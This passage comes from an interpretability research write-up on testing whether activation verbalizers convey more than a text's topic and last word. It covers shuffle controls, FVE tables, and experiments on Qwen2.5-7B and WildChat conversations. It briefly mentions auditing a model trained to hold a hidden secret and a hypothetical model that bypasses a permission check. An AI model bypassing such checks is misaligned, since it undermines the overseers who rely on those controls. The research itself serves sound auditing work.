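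The audit of Haiku 3.5 probably went better because its secret came from special training and wasn't apparent in ordinary conversations, whereas most behaviours in the CHIVE test were simple, such as coding mistakes, and had causes in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues add that Anthropic's own audits are often about what a model believed, not what it would have done under other conditions, but that claims about beliefs tend to imply a prediction. If a model bypassed a permission check because it thought this was legitimate, it presumably wouldn't have bypassed the check without that belief. They conclude that causal claims from these tools are only suggestive until someone tests them by intervention.

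Denamganaï gave Qwen2.5-7B multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion. The task was to tell whether the hint had caused the model's answer, which the conversation alone doesn't show. Running the model without the hint showed whether it had. A linear probe could detect the difference from the activation, but the verbalizer's explanations never mentioned the hint. On questions where readers couldn't use knowledge of the correct answers as a shortcut, they could tell little from the explanations about whether the hint had caused the answer.

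### A shuffle that holds the topic fixed

A shuffle like the one for label copies can test whether an explanation says more than the text's topic and last word. The experimenter exchanges explanations only among activations whose texts share both. An explanation that describes only the topic and last word will fit its new activation as well as its old one.

The earlier example shows why the matching matters. Its made-up variance shares are 40% for the topic, 35% for the last word and 25% for other details. The second explanation in the table also captures half of the variance due to other details.

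| What the explanation conveys | FVE, own activation | FVE, shuffled across all texts | FVE, shuffled within topic and last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic and last word | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| Topic, last word and half the details | 0.875 | −0.875 | 0.625 |

Shuffling across all texts ruins both explanations' scores, so it can't distinguish the two. Dingeto's chance level has the same limitation, because an explanation can beat it just by naming the right topic. Shuffling within matched groups lowers only the second explanation's score, by 0.25, although the details had added only 0.125. The drop overstates what the details add, as it did with a frozen reader, and retraining the reconstructor on shuffled pairs would again correct this.

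Denamganaï's main experiment is the closest published test. It used 96 conversations from WildChat, a dataset of users' chats with ChatGPT. A language model wrote short true descriptions of each conversation and, for each description, up to eight false versions that changed one or two claims. Qwen2.5-7B then read the conversation, and a judge tried to pick the true description using the autoencoder's explanation of one of Qwen's activations. For comparison, the judge repeated the task with an explanation from a different conversation. The score is the share of false versions ranked below the true description, with ties counting as half.

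| What the judge reads | True description against those of other conversations | True description against altered versions | The same, with evidence from another conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 0.857 | 0.615 | 0.563 |
| Conversation | 0.970 | 0.999 | 0.603 |

The explanation was usually enough to identify the conversation but barely helped to separate true claims from false ones. For Qwen, the score rose from 0.563 with the swapped explanation to 0.615 with the real one, which closed 12% of the gap to a perfect score. For Gemma-3-12B the figure was 26%. Altered versions mostly keep the broad subject of the original, so these gains are evidence that the explanations contain a little information beyond the topic. Qwen's gain persisted when the true description was reworded.

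The exchange in this experiment didn't match conversations on topic or last word. A matched version would need these steps:

1. Take one activation from each of many documents, all at the same layer. Group them by last word and by a topic assigned without using the model's activations.
2. Have the verbalizer explain each activation.
3. Ask a reader questions about the details of each text, and score an independent reconstructor on each activation.
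4. Exchange the explanations within each group many times, and compare the original scores with the shuffled ones.

Taking one activation per document prevents a mistake that Dingeto reports. In one control, the supposedly mismatched activations often came from another position in the same document, and a probe scored 0.163, above chance. Pairing activations from distant parts of the dataset brought the score down to chance.

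If the matched shuffle made no difference to the reader's answers about the text, the explanations would give that reader nothing beyond the topic and the last word. If the answers became worse, the explanations would contain real details, but a good summary of the text could contain them too. The next step would be to compare the explanations with summaries of equal length written by a model that never saw the activation.

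A test for privileged information would have to hold the whole text fixed, which is impossible with a single model because the same text always produces the same activation. But the experimenter could train several copies of a model on different invented facts, give them all the same text, and have one verbalizer describe each copy's activation. A reader would then try to tell from each description which facts that copy had learned. Exchanging the descriptions among the copies would leave the text and the verbalizer's own knowledge unchanged, so any drop in the reader's accuracy would have to come from information in the activations. The test requires a verbalizer that works across differently trained versions of the same model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw signs that one does. Li and colleagues found that Patchscopes and LIT scored zero on people known only to the target model,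 which suggests that both would fail the test.
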